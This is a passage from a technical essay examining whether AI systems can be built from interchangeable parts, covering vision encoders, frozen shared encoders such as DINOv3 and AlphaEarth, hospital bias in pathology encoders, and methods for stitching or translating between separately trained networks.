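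Brown and colleagues think that Shukor and colleagues missed the encoder's advantage because they may have trained their encoder too slowly, and because they averaged results over text and images, which hid a difference that appears only on images. The disagreement between Brown and Chen and their colleagues is harder to resolve. Brown and colleagues found that models without an encoder needed about three times as much computing at every size and showed no sign of catching up, even though some training runs used several times more computing than the predicted crossover. However, they trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of data, and Chen and colleagues expect the crossover to come later in that case. The two groups also used different measures and different kinds of network. Very large models may still be able to do without a dedicated vision part, but the evidence for this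 is an extrapolation.

Developers also haven't settled whether to train a model in parts or as a whole. Brown and colleagues note that Kimi K3's image encoder is trained from scratch with the rest of the model. Thinking Machines released Inkling as "encoder-free", but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder with 292 million weights.

Developers also have to decide when to add images to training. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) used a pretrained encoder in every model, kept the amount of data fixed, and varied when images were introduced. Adding them late improved predictions on image captions but damaged the model's handling of text. The damage stayed about the same in bigger models, while the advantage on captions halved with each fourfold increase in model size. The better caption predictions also didn't lead to better scores on vision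 tests. Liew and colleagues therefore prefer to mix images in from the start for large models. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that training on text and images together from the start can also improve spatial reasoning in plain text. Developers who train the language and vision parts separately would miss that gain.

These experiments support dividing a model into specialised parts much more than they support getting those parts from other developers. Vision seems to benefit from having its own weights, at least in models of the sizes tested, but a developer who is training a whole model anyway gains little by getting those weights from someone else. A camera company with a few thousand labelled photographs is in a very different position, because it doesn't have the resources to train an encoder.

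### Whether training finds the parts by itself

If nobody knows how best to divide a task, perhaps a network can work it out. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial problems where they knew the right division in advance. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects one of up to 32 rules. The correct answer is

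y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

with different values of α and β for each rule. A perfectly modular network would have one module per rule and always use the right one.

The researchers trained about 20,000 models. Some were single networks with no modules. Some had as many modules as there were rules and had to learn which to use. In others, the researchers assigned each rule its own module by hand. The hand-assigned networks usually performed best, by a large margin when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the single networks did about as well and sometimes better.

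The networks that had to find the division themselves beat the single networks only slightly. These modular networks tended to leave some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules using only the label c helped only a little. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular designs can work very well but that ordinary end-to-end training doesn't find the good solutions. They suggested that methods such as forcing the network to spread work evenly among its modules might help. Their test problems were much simpler than real work, and they didn't tune the training settings for each model.

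Shukor and colleagues used a method of that kind in their mixture-of-experts models, and some experts specialised in images and others in text without being assigned to either. These models also beat versions in which the researchers had made those assignments by hand. The artificial problems gave the opposite result, probably because "image" and "text" are much cruder categories than the exact rules that Mittal and colleagues had. People know only roughly how to divide a real task, and a network may find a better division.

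But the divisions that networks learn would be hard to turn into separate products. In Shukor and colleagues' models, experts specialised strongly in the early and final layers but less in the middle, where they handled images and text together. Chen and colleagues found something similar in models without an encoder, whose early layers gradually took over the encoder's job. A supplier would have no clean way to separate the visual processing from the rest of these networks and sell it on its own.

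## What one shared encoder can supply to many task models

A company that can't afford to train an encoder can use someone else's, as long as that encoder works well for tasks its makers didn't plan for. The second premise of the Lego forecast is that one encoder can work well for many such tasks. The most direct test is to pretrain an encoder with no particular task in mind, freeze it, and measure how well small heads perform using its representations.

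### From unlabelled images to a small head

Meta's DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. During training, two copies of the network receive different crops of the same photograph, perhaps a dog's head and the whole dog on a lawn. Training adjusts the first copy so that its output matches the second's, while the second copy's weights are a running average of the first's. The crops differ in position, size and colour, so the network can produce matching outputs only by responding to what the crops have in common, such as the dog.

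An engineer then freezes the encoder f and trains a head on labelled examples. The simplest kind is a linear head:

y = Wf(x) + b

Here x is the image, f(x) is its representation, W is a grid of weights with one row per possible answer, and b holds one offset per answer. To score an answer, the model multiplies the numbers in f(x) by the weights in that answer's row, adds up the results, and adds the answer's offset. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Training changes only W and b.

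A task model built on a shared encoder can need very few labels. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind encoder that turns satellite and other data into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. The encoder has about 480 million weights, but an agronomist who wants to know which squares contain soybeans can use a linear classifier with only 64 weights and one offset. With 65 adjustable numbers, the classifier can fit almost any labels on 65 squares, even random ones, so a perfect fit on that few is no evidence that it will work on others. It would practically never fit random labels on 300 squares, so if it separates soybeans from everything else on 300 correctly labelled squares, it will probably do well on similar land elsewhere.

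The largest DINOv3 produces 4,096 numbers for an image, so even a head with one weight per number has more weights than a few hundred labels can determine. The head can still do well if pretraining has already put images of similar things close together, because many different boundaries will then separate the groups about equally well. Sometimes it is enough to give each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, without training a head at all.

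### What no head can recover

Freezing the encoder also puts a ceiling on every head, for the same reason that a planner can't tell apart two scenes with the same description. Let Y be the right answer, X the image and Z = f(X) its representation. For any head h, the data-processing inequality gives

I(Y; h(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Processing an image can preserve information about the answer or lose it, but can't add any.

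If cracked and sound parts are equally common, the right answer carries one bit of information. If the representation keeps only half a bit of it, no head can be right more than about 89% of the time, regardless of its size or how many labels it learns from.

Encoders probably rarely erase a detail completely. The detail may survive in a form that a larger head can use but a linear head can't. If the encoder has lost the information, engineers can recover it only by changing the encoder or going back to the image. A bad score from a linear head therefore doesn't show whether the encoder lost the information or kept it in a form that the head can't use.

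### The cost of twenty tasks

A company might have 20 image tasks, a shared encoder with 300 million weights and a head with 2 million weights for each task. These sizes are realistic, since DINOv3's "Large" version has 300 million weights and *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes an X-ray classification head with about 2.1 million.

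- Separate models: 20 × (300 million + 2 million) = 6.04 billion weights
- Shared encoder: 300 million + 20 × 2 million = 0.34 billion weights

The shared system has about 18 times fewer weights to store, whatever inputs the tasks use. Training also takes less compute, because engineers can run the encoder once over the training images, save the representations and train every head on them. *CanViT* (2026) did this with DINOv3 and found that it made trying many training settings practical.

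A shared encoder saves more computing when more tasks use the same image. One pass through the Large encoder takes about 721 billion arithmetic operations for an image of 512 × 512 pixels, and a small head adds very little. If all 20 tasks use the same frame, the shared system needs one encoder pass, while separate models need 20 in total. If each task has its own camera, both systems need 20 passes, and sharing saves almost no computing. In general, k tasks that use m different images need m passes with a shared encoder and k without one.

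Phones could benefit from this saving because many of their features use the same photograph. *Shared Neural Space* (2025) proposes an encoder for phones whose output would replace pixels as the common input to several task modules.

These figures exclude pretraining. Siméoni and colleagues used about 61,000 GPU-hours for the final run of their largest encoder, and roughly 9 million for the whole project. Few companies with 20 tasks would spend that much, so most can have such an encoder only if someone else pays to train it.

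The sums also assume that a frozen encoder can be as small as a fine-tuned one, which DINOv3's best-known results don't show. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, the frozen 7-billion-weight encoder with a 100-million-weight head scored 66.1, while a fine-tuned rival with a 300-million-weight encoder scored 65.9. Twenty copies of the rival would have about 6 billion weights, compared with 8.7 billion for the frozen encoder and 20 heads. The 7-billion-weight encoder also needs about 20 times as much computing per image as the Large version, so it would take about 20 tasks on the same image to break even on computing.

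Siméoni and colleagues distilled their model into smaller versions that come close to the original on a variety of tasks, so a company could probably recover much of the saving.

### How far DINOv3 goes without fine-tuning

DINOv3 is strong evidence for the premise because it can do a wide range of tasks while frozen. In image segmentation, it tied with the best earlier system, whose developers had trained all 2.2 billion weights for the task. In estimating depth from a single photograph, it set records on almost every measure, beating systems with fine-tuned encoders.

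The segmentation "head" had 927 million weights, however, three times as many as the whole encoder in the cost example. Heads aren't always small.

DINOv3 also did well on images unlike its training data. Siméoni and colleagues trained one version on web images and another on 493 million satellite images, then tested both on satellite tasks with their weights frozen. Between them, the two versions set records on 12 of 15 tasks. The web version had slightly better averages on a standard set of classification and segmentation tasks. The satellite version was better at estimating tree height, with an average error of 2.02 metres across a French dataset, compared with 2.17 for the web version. An encoder trained on web images can apparently recognise a field or a road from above, but training on images from the relevant sensor helps when the task is to measure a physical quantity.

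DINOv3 did less well on motion, scoring 70.1% on a video test that depends on how things move, against 73.8% for an encoder trained on video.

Industrial inspection is a harder test for a shared encoder. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), a study by the tyre maker Michelin and the University of Clermont Auvergne, compared a small distilled DINOv3 with the same kind of network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The researchers tested both on defects in steel and rubber, aircraft in aerial photographs, and X-rays of metal castings. With frozen encoders, DINOv3 had no clear advantage. When fine-tuned, DINOv3 did better on ordinary images, but on X-rays the older ImageNet encoder did better both frozen and fine-tuned.

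A frozen DINOv3 can work on some X-rays and scans. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a system that adds a light head to the frozen encoder and gets leading results on several kinds of medical image. But the newest general encoder may not be the best one for an unusual sensor.

### Maps from published numbers

AlphaEarth Foundations is closer to a component that one company supplies to others, because people who didn't work on the encoder can build on its output. Google hasn't released the model, but it has published the model's 64 numbers for each square of land for every year from 2017. Anyone can download them and train a small mapping head on them.

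Brown and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaEarth's embeddings on 15 mapping problems, including crop types, oil palm plantations and water loss from land. They used only linear heads and nearest-neighbour methods, with a maximum of between 49 and 300 labels per class, depending on the problem. AlphaEarth's errors were about 24% smaller on average than those of the next-best method. Its lead fell to about 10% with ten labels per class and 4% with one. The next-best method varied between problems, so a mapmaker without AlphaEarth would have had to choose a method for each one.

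DeepMind chose these tests, and results from elsewhere are more mixed. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reviews several independent studies, including one in which spectral indices (simple formulas that combine a few colour bands) outperformed AlphaEarth's numbers.

In *OlmoEarth*, Herzog, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEarth with their own encoder from the Allen Institute for AI, which can be fine-tuned because it is open. The table gives each frozen encoder's best result, using either a trained head or nearest neighbours.

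| Task | AlphaEarth, frozen | OlmoEarth, frozen | OlmoEarth, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop types in Nandi County, Kenya (accuracy, %) | 66.0 | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Land cover in southern Kenya (accuracy, %) | 81 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Ecosystem types in North Africa (accuracy, %) | 61.2 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Moisture of vegetation (error, lower is better) | 23.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Solar farms (overlap with true area, %) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

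Fine-tuning beat the frozen version on all five tasks, but by about two points or less on four of them. On the fifth, Kenyan crops, it gained 16 points. Telling coffee from maize and sugarcane in one county may depend on details that few other tasks use, so pretraining may not have made them easy to extract. AlphaEarth users can't fix this by fine-tuning, because the published numbers come without the encoder.

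### What freezing costs

Herzog and colleagues found an even bigger gap on a test of mapping cashew plantations in Benin. A linear head on their frozen encoder scored 32.3, and fine-tuning raised this to 79.8. But Siméoni and colleagues report 96.0 with a frozen DINOv3 on a version of the same test, so freezing alone can't explain the low score. The choice of encoder, head and image size also matters a lot.

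Some faults seem to lie in the frozen features. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested how well networks recognise objects in unusual surroundings. A standard linear head on DINOv3 scored 23.9 points lower with the least typical surroundings than with the most typical. Training the head on pictures with objects pasted into new scenes cut the gap to 6.0 points, but no method tested closed it while the encoder stayed frozen. In a comparison where the encoder was fine-tuned, the same training left no gap. With the standard head, the gap grew with each generation of the encoder, from 19.3 points for the first DINO to 21.5 and then 23.9, so an encoder that is better on average can be worse for a particular purpose.

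Fine-tuned encoders can lose less accuracy than frozen ones when labels are scarce, even though freezing leaves less to learn. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of recognising infrastructure in satellite images, cut the training labels to 30%. Linear heads on frozen encoders lost less accuracy than an ordinary supervised model, but fine-tuned encoders lost the least.

The order of training also matters. *PAGE* (2026) found that unfreezing DINOv3 from the start gave worse predictions of where a person in a photograph is looking. Training the task head first and then briefly fine-tuning the encoder improved all nine measures, and the largest model beat humans on seven of them. However, *PAGE* fine-tuned separate copies of the encoder for the scene and for the person's head, so even this one task didn't use a single shared encoder.

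A compromise is to adapt the encoder once for a whole field and then freeze it again. Everyone in the field can still share it, which keeps most of the saving. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapts the encoder using metadata that organisations already have. On a satellite test, continuing label-free training on images from the field raised accuracy for the worst-served group of images from 30.0% to 35.1%, and adding the metadata raised it to 36.8%.

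### Tissue slides and the hospital signature

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides. A scan of a whole slide is too large for most networks, so engineers cut it into tiles, run each tile through a frozen encoder, and train a head to combine the resulting representations into one prediction. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* tested 19 pathology encoders this way on 31 tasks and about 9,500 slides. The heads predicted features of the tissue, biomarkers that guide treatment, and how patients would fare.

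Individual heads can perform quite well. In *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, a head using the best encoder ranked a high-risk tumour above a lower-risk one about 81% of the time, a relative improvement of 8.6% over an older general image network.

These encoders also record where a slide came from. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, sometimes with visible results. Sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show that one Dutch hospital's slides are markedly more purple than another's. Pretraining without labels provides no information that the purple is medically irrelevant. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) that these methods capture any differences in the data.

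Kömen and colleagues built the PathoROB benchmark using tissue from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes, and tested 20 encoders on it. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, a simple classifier could identify which hospital a slide came from with 88–98% accuracy, based on the encoders' representations.

Their robustness index measures whether biology or the hospital matters more. For each tile, it looks at the tiles with the most similar representations. Let SO be the number of these neighbours that have the same tissue class but come from another hospital, and OS the number that have a different class but come from the same hospital. Then

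robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

A perfect encoder would score 1, and a score of 0.5 means the two influences are equal. The 20 encoders in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) scored from 0.463 to 0.877.

A head can give hospital information no weight, so a high share of it doesn't harm a diagnosis by itself. It can cause errors when the head's training labels correlate with the hospital. Suppose most cancerous tiles come from hospital A and most healthy ones from hospital B. Let c be +1 for features of cancer and −1 for healthy tissue, and let h be +1 for hospital A and −1 for B. Both predict the label, so training might produce the score c + 1.5h, with a positive total meaning cancer. A cancerous tile from hospital B then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the head classifies it as healthy. Kömen and colleagues saw a real case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because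 its hospital was associated with healthy tissue.

This weakens one of the main arguments for a shared encoder. A hospital with only a few hundred labels benefits most from a ready-made encoder, but those labels are likely to come from very few places. A head can't learn to ignore a signature if the signature and the disease always vary together in its training examples.

More varied training examples help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found encouraging robustness in several pathology models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains. Kömen and colleagues also tried correcting image colours and adjusting the frozen representations. Both reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and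 trains an added module to remove hospital information from its output. Disease classification stayed as good or improved.

The largest recent gains come from changing the encoder. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a public collection of images of the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners. The researchers trained small adapters so that an encoder would give matching representations to the same spot under different conditions, but distinct ones to different spots. The robustness index rose for all seven encoders tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for the weakest and from 0.861 to 0.909 for the strongest. Accuracy on most other tasks held steady or improved, though the stated confidence of several models became less reliable.

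The researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated. But the encoders got better at matching tissue across stains and scanners that the researchers had kept out of training, which suggests that much of the gain is real. As with any fine-tuned encoder, adopters should expect to retrain or at least recheck their existing heads.

### Tasks that harm each other

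Training one task's head on a frozen encoder can't make the other heads worse, but training the shared weights on several tasks at once can reduce performance on some of them.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' errors, meaning the directions in which changing the shared weights would increase each error fastest. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂), which changes the first task's error by about

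−η(‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂)

If the gradients point in similar directions, g₁·g₂ is positive and the second task helps the first. If they oppose each other strongly enough, the whole expression becomes positive and the first task gets worse. This can easily happen when g₂ is much larger than g₁, for example because the second task has far more data. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists unequal data, opposing gradients and tasks that need different representations as causes of such harm.

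The effect of training tasks together varies widely between models. *SocialFusion* (2025) trained three vision-language models on five tasks about reading social situations. For two of the models, training on all five tasks together beat training on each separately on only two of ten measures. For the third, it did so on seven. The paper's own design avoided the harm from joint training, so the tasks themselves weren't incompatible.

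*MTV* (2026) found much less conflict when it trained one image encoder to match captions, learn from unlabelled images, locate described objects and estimate depth. For the pairs of goals it measured, the gradients agreed on average and opposed each other in about 16–24% of training batches. Training on all the goals together also worked better than adding them one at a time.

Even an encoder trained without labels can have this problem. Siméoni and colleagues found that long training kept improving DINOv3's performance on whole images while its representations of small regions got worse. A sign reader and a people counter would therefore work best with encoders stopped at different points in training. The researchers fixed this by adding a training stage that keeps the relationships between regions stable.

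Developers can also share more than the encoder. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) tested robot controllers built on 17 frozen encoders across 12 tasks. Separate controllers for each task succeeded 26.9% of the time on average, compared with 23.6% for one controller trained on all the tasks. The single controller received only a twelfth as much training as the separate controllers combined, so some of the gap may come from less training rather than interference between tasks. Many buyers would accept a loss of about three percentage points to maintain one controller instead of 12.

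### The tasks that suit a shared encoder

A shared encoder works well for recognising, locating and outlining ordinary things in images, for estimating depth, and for identifying broad types of land cover. These tasks use details that many other tasks also need, so pretraining tends to preserve those details. A shared encoder works less well for unusual sensors, for motion, and for distinctions that matter mainly to one customer, such as those between the crops of one county. In medicine, a frozen encoder can support many useful heads, but each head needs testing on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

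Even where sharing works, combining a few encoders may work better than using one. *Better Together* (2026) combined the published numbers of AlphaEarth and three other Earth encoders, and the combinations beat the best single encoder on four of six tasks. In the benchmark of 19 pathology encoders, pairing the two strongest beat either one alone in 55% of tasks. A buyer who combines two encoders pays for both, but this still costs far less than training one.

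Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, so it supports sharing an encoder for perception much more than for office work.

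## Joining networks that were trained separately

The third premise of the Lego forecast is that engineers can cheaply join parts from different makers. If a buyer attaches one company's task head to another company's encoder, the software may run without errors but give useless answers, because the two companies' encoders can arrange the same information differently.

### Why matching sizes are not enough

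Part of the problem exists even between networks that compute exactly the same thing. Take a small network with one hidden layer. W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units, W₂ holds the weights out of them, and s is a simple function that acts on each unit separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Let P be a permutation, which puts the hidden units in a different order, and Pᵀ the reverse of it. Then

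W₂ s(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) s(PW₁x)

Since s acts on every unit in the same way, reordering before s gives the same result as reordering after it, and Pᵀ then restores the original order. The two networks give the same output for every input, although their weights are arranged differently. A layer with only 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing in training favours any of them.

If an engineer attaches the original head, W₂, to the first half of the reordered network, the output is W₂P s(W₁x), without the Pᵀ that undid the reordering. A weight meant for whiskers now multiplies the number for wheels. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, point out that networks have other symmetries of this kind. With some functions s, for example, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit doesn't change the output. These symmetries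 are also why averaging the weights of two separately trained networks often produces a network that doesn't work.

Encoders can also differ by a rotation, which mixes the numbers together. Here are two encoders that turn a picture into two numbers:

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

A head trained on A has weights (1, −1), and a positive score means "cat". On A, the cat scores 1 and the dog scores −1, so the head classifies both correctly. B is A rotated by 90 degrees. On B, the cat scores 0 − 1 = −1 and the dog scores −1 + 0 = −1, so the head classifies both as dogs. B still separates the cat from the dog, and a head with weights (1, 1) would classify both correctly.

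In his thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) compares this to languages that use different words for the same concept. He argues that the way to translate between two networks is through correspondence, which means knowing that a particular item in one network's space represents the same thing as a particular item in the other's. The methods below differ mainly in how they establish this correspondence.

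### Training a layer in between

The most direct remedy is a stitching layer. In the example, it only has to turn B's (u, v) into (v, −u). The cat becomes (1, 0), the dog becomes (0, 1), and the old head works again. Two matched examples are enough to find this rule. A linear layer between two real encoders that each output 1,024 numbers has about a million weights, and each matched example gives 1,024 equations, so an engineer needs at least 1,024 examples and preferably many more. The examples don't need labels, so anyone who can run both encoders can make them by feeding the same pictures to each.

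In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut trained image encoders in the middle and attached the early layers of one to the later layers of another. Their main pair was Meta's DINOv2, the predecessor to DINOv3, and Google's SigLIP2, each with 24 layers. DINOv2 learned from images alone, while SigLIP2 learned from images with text. The researchers froze both encoders, trained only a small two-layer network at the join, and tested the result on fMoW, a difficult set of labelled satellite images. With a linear head, DINOv2 alone scored 46.7% and SigLIP2 alone scored 53.5%.

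A stitching layer is usually trained by adjusting it until the final answers are right. When the researchers used this method to connect DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2, the combined network scored 25.1%, far below either model alone. They think this happened because the training signal had to travel back through more than 20 frozen layers to reach the stitching layer, the only part it could change.

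Another common method trains the stitching layer to reproduce SigLIP2's own features at the join. The researchers got a very close match there, but the small remaining errors grew through the later layers. They instead trained the stitching layer until the combined network's final features matched SigLIP2's, which needs no labels, and only then trained that layer on the task. The table gives accuracy on the satellite images for joins from DINOv2 into SigLIP2.

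| Position of the join | Task training only | Matching at the join first | Matching final features first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 25.1% | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| Layer 14 | 62.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Layer 18 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| Layer 22 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 71.8% |

The new method doubled the score at layer 2 to 51.7%, still a little below SigLIP2 alone. At layer 18 the stitched network scored 72.0%, far above either model with a plain linear head, but it also has extra trainable weights. To measure their effect, the researchers added the same extra layer to each model by itself. At layer 22, DINOv2 then scored 69.9% and SigLIP2 68.9%, against 71.8% for the stitched network. Most of the improvement there therefore came from the extra layer, and about two points came from combining the models. At layer 14 the better single model scored 62.0% and the stitched network 68.0%, a gap that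 added capacity can't explain.

The advantage was usually smaller on other tests. On a test of identifying aircraft types, the network that switched from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 14 scored 87.6%, slightly below the better control's 88.1%. Stitching also can't make up for poor early layers. When these came from CLIP, an older encoder that did worse on these tests, the stitched network did worse than the stronger model that supplied its later layers. Every head on a frozen encoder is likewise limited by the quality of the encoder's output.

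The most encouraging result for the Lego forecast is that stitching layers can be reused across tasks. Mai and colleagues trained one set of stitching layers on 1.1 million general images, for no particular task. With a linear head on top, the network that ran from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scored 53.8% on the satellite images, compared with 54.7% when the stitching layer was trained on those images. On a test of animal species, the general version did as well or better. One firm could therefore make a stitching layer between two popular encoders, and others could use it for tasks the firm never considered.

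Stitching can also reduce computation. Some systems run several image encoders at once because each is good at different things. The researchers let the encoders share their early layers, called a trunk, and kept their later layers separate. Four complete encoders had 1.58 billion weights and took 96 milliseconds per image. With a shared trunk of 14 layers, they had 0.82 billion weights and took 44 milliseconds. The researchers then tested accuracy in a system that answers questions about images using CLIP and DINOv2. Adding a complete second encoder doubles the computation needed for encoding. Sharing 14 layers kept 84% of the second encoder's benefit with 39% more computation than a single encoder, and sharing 22 layers kept 45% of it with 4.3% more.

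All of this requires the weights of both encoders and a way to run the training signal through one of them. A customer who reaches an encoder only through a paid online service has neither. But hospitals can often share trained models when they can't share patients' scans, and Guijt and colleagues studied this case using networks that outline structures in medical images. A network trained on one institution's scans did notably worse on the others'. Combining the networks' final answers improved performance on unfamiliar scans but reduced it on each institution's own. Joining the networks through a pair of stitching layers recovered most of that loss and kept the improvement on unfamiliar scans, but it requires each hospital to run parts of two networks.

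### Joining language models near the output

Language models are harder to join, at least with simple methods. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, took the final representation z_B from one language model and fitted a linear layer with an offset to turn it into another model's representation:

ẑ_A = W z_B + b

The conversion required only the same texts run through both models, so it works even with embeddings bought from an online service. A linear classifier trained on Cohere's embeddings sorted news stories with 91.9% accuracy, and it scored 91.5% on converted embeddings from Google's Gemini. Accuracy fell more, from 97.0% to 91.2%, when the task was to classify questions by type.

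The conversion partly works on kinds of text it was not fitted on. When it was fitted on Wikipedia text and film reviews, three pairs of models scored between 71% and 86% on the news stories, compared with 92–93% for classifiers trained on the full set of labelled stories. Adding 128 news stories to the fitting data raised the scores to 88–89%.

Gorbett and Jana also tried to generate text this way. They ran the body of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and passed its converted final representation to the output head of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The output head is a language model's last layer, which turns a representation into a choice of the next token. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the hybrid got 68% right, compared with 70% for Qwen alone and 58% for Llama alone. Llama's body with Qwen's head got 48%.

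These hybrids show less than they seem to, because the body does nearly all the computation. A hybrid that scores about as well as its body has only changed how it outputs its answers. Many pairs couldn't do even that. Among 23 pairs of larger models, success depended heavily on whether the two models split text into the same tokens. Pairs whose tokens matched more than about 70% of the time wrote coherent text, while those that matched less than about 25% of the time failed. Human judges gave the better hybrids an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the better ordinary models.

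When Gorbett and Jana joined Qwen and Llama a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, the hybrids scored 0% in both directions. They conclude that the models are compatible only in their last one or two layers, and that this is not evidence of shared reasoning. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, because they tested different depths on only one pair of models. They also used a linear map fitted to match the representations at the join, and Mai and colleagues found that this kind of matching leaves errors that grow in later layers. A nonlinear layer trained against the final output might do better. So far, the evidence that engineers can swap the internal layers of networks comes from image encoders.

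### Agreed landmarks

Engineers can also avoid training a layer for each new pair. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, pick a fixed list of example inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar it is to each of them. For an encoder E and anchors a₁ to a_k, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = (cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(a_k)))

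Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The cat and dog pictures from the example can serve as the two anchors. On both encoders, the cat has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the dog, so its relative representation is (1, 0), and the dog's is (0, 1). The head with weights (1, −1) is now right on both encoders. It also works for new pictures. If A puts a fox at (0.6, 0.8), B puts it at (−0.8, 0.6). Both give the relative representation (0.6, 0.8) and a score of −0.2, so the head groups the fox with the dogs.

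This works because turning a space doesn't change the angles in it. An encoder C that doubles A's first number and leaves the second alone would stretch the space unevenly, which does change the angles. The fox would then be at (1.2, 0.8), with similarities of about 0.83 to the cat and 0.55 to the dog. The score would become +0.28, so the head would now classify the fox as a cat.

To use the method, engineers run the same anchors through both encoders. They need no labels and no further training when they swap encoders, but they must have trained the head on relative representations from the start, so the method doesn't help with a head already trained on A's raw numbers. Sellers would have to settle on the anchors before making their heads, which is a mild form of fixing the interface in advance.

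Moschella and colleagues first tested their method on two older word encoders with about 20,000 words in common. The two encoders' raw vectors for the same word were practically unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. When each word was instead represented by its similarity to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average rose to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other encoder was usually the word itself.

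Anchors work much like the shared apple in Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. He was right that separately trained networks end up with incompatible representations, but matching those representations can take much less work than he expected if the encoders were trained on similar material.

The results on real tasks are mixed. The researchers trained heads on one language encoder, swapped in another, and measured how well the combined network sorted questions by type. The average score was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 88.1 when each head kept its own encoder and 21.5 when they made the same swap using the encoders' raw outputs. They also trained a head to tell good ratings from bad in English product reviews. It scored 90.1 with its English encoder, 82.8 with a Spanish encoder on Spanish reviews, and 65.7 with a Japanese encoder on Japanese reviews, though it was trained only on English reviews.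 The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations.

Swapping the encoder lowers scores much more when the task requires fine distinctions. When one image head sorted pictures into 20 broad groups, the swap lowered its score from 91.9 to between 76.8 and 84.3. When the task had 1,000 categories, the score of a head of the same kind fell from 78.9 to between 30.8 and 48.3. Few buyers would accept a loss that large to avoid training a small layer.

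### Translation without matched examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that can match two text encoders even when they have no examples in common. It needs a large set of embeddings from each encoder. The two sets can come from different texts, provided the texts are broadly alike, and the source encoder can be unknown.

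The idea is similar to matching islands on two unlabelled maps by the distances between them. With only two islands this would fail, because the distance is the same if they swap places. Vec2vec converts each embedding into a common intermediate form and then into the other encoder's form. During training, a second network learns to tell converted embeddings from real ones, while the converter learns to make them harder to tell apart. Training also penalises the converter if an embedding changes after being converted to the other form and back, or if texts that were close together end up far apart.

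The researchers trained converters on a million embeddings from each encoder. They then tested whether each converted embedding was closer to the right text's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For encoders built on different underlying models, the converters were right between 82% and 100% of the time. Without conversion, the rate was about zero.

The method has clear weaknesses. Jha and colleagues trained it on questions and passages from Wikipedia, and when they tried it on medical records, one converter's success rate fell from 95% to 8%. Conversions to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, were right anywhere from 72% of the time to almost never. Training is also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. It requires a lot of data too. In one test, cutting the source encoder's million embeddings to 50,000 lowered the success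 rate from 92% to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%.

A simpler version, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), fixes some of this. It groups each encoder's embeddings into clusters, matches the two sets of clusters using the similarities within each set, then fits a linear map and refines it repeatedly. Dar reports equal or better results with 60,000 embeddings, compared with 2 million for the original, and the method runs on an ordinary processor. Researchers have also matched speech to text without paired examples, though *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this still does worse than training on paired examples.

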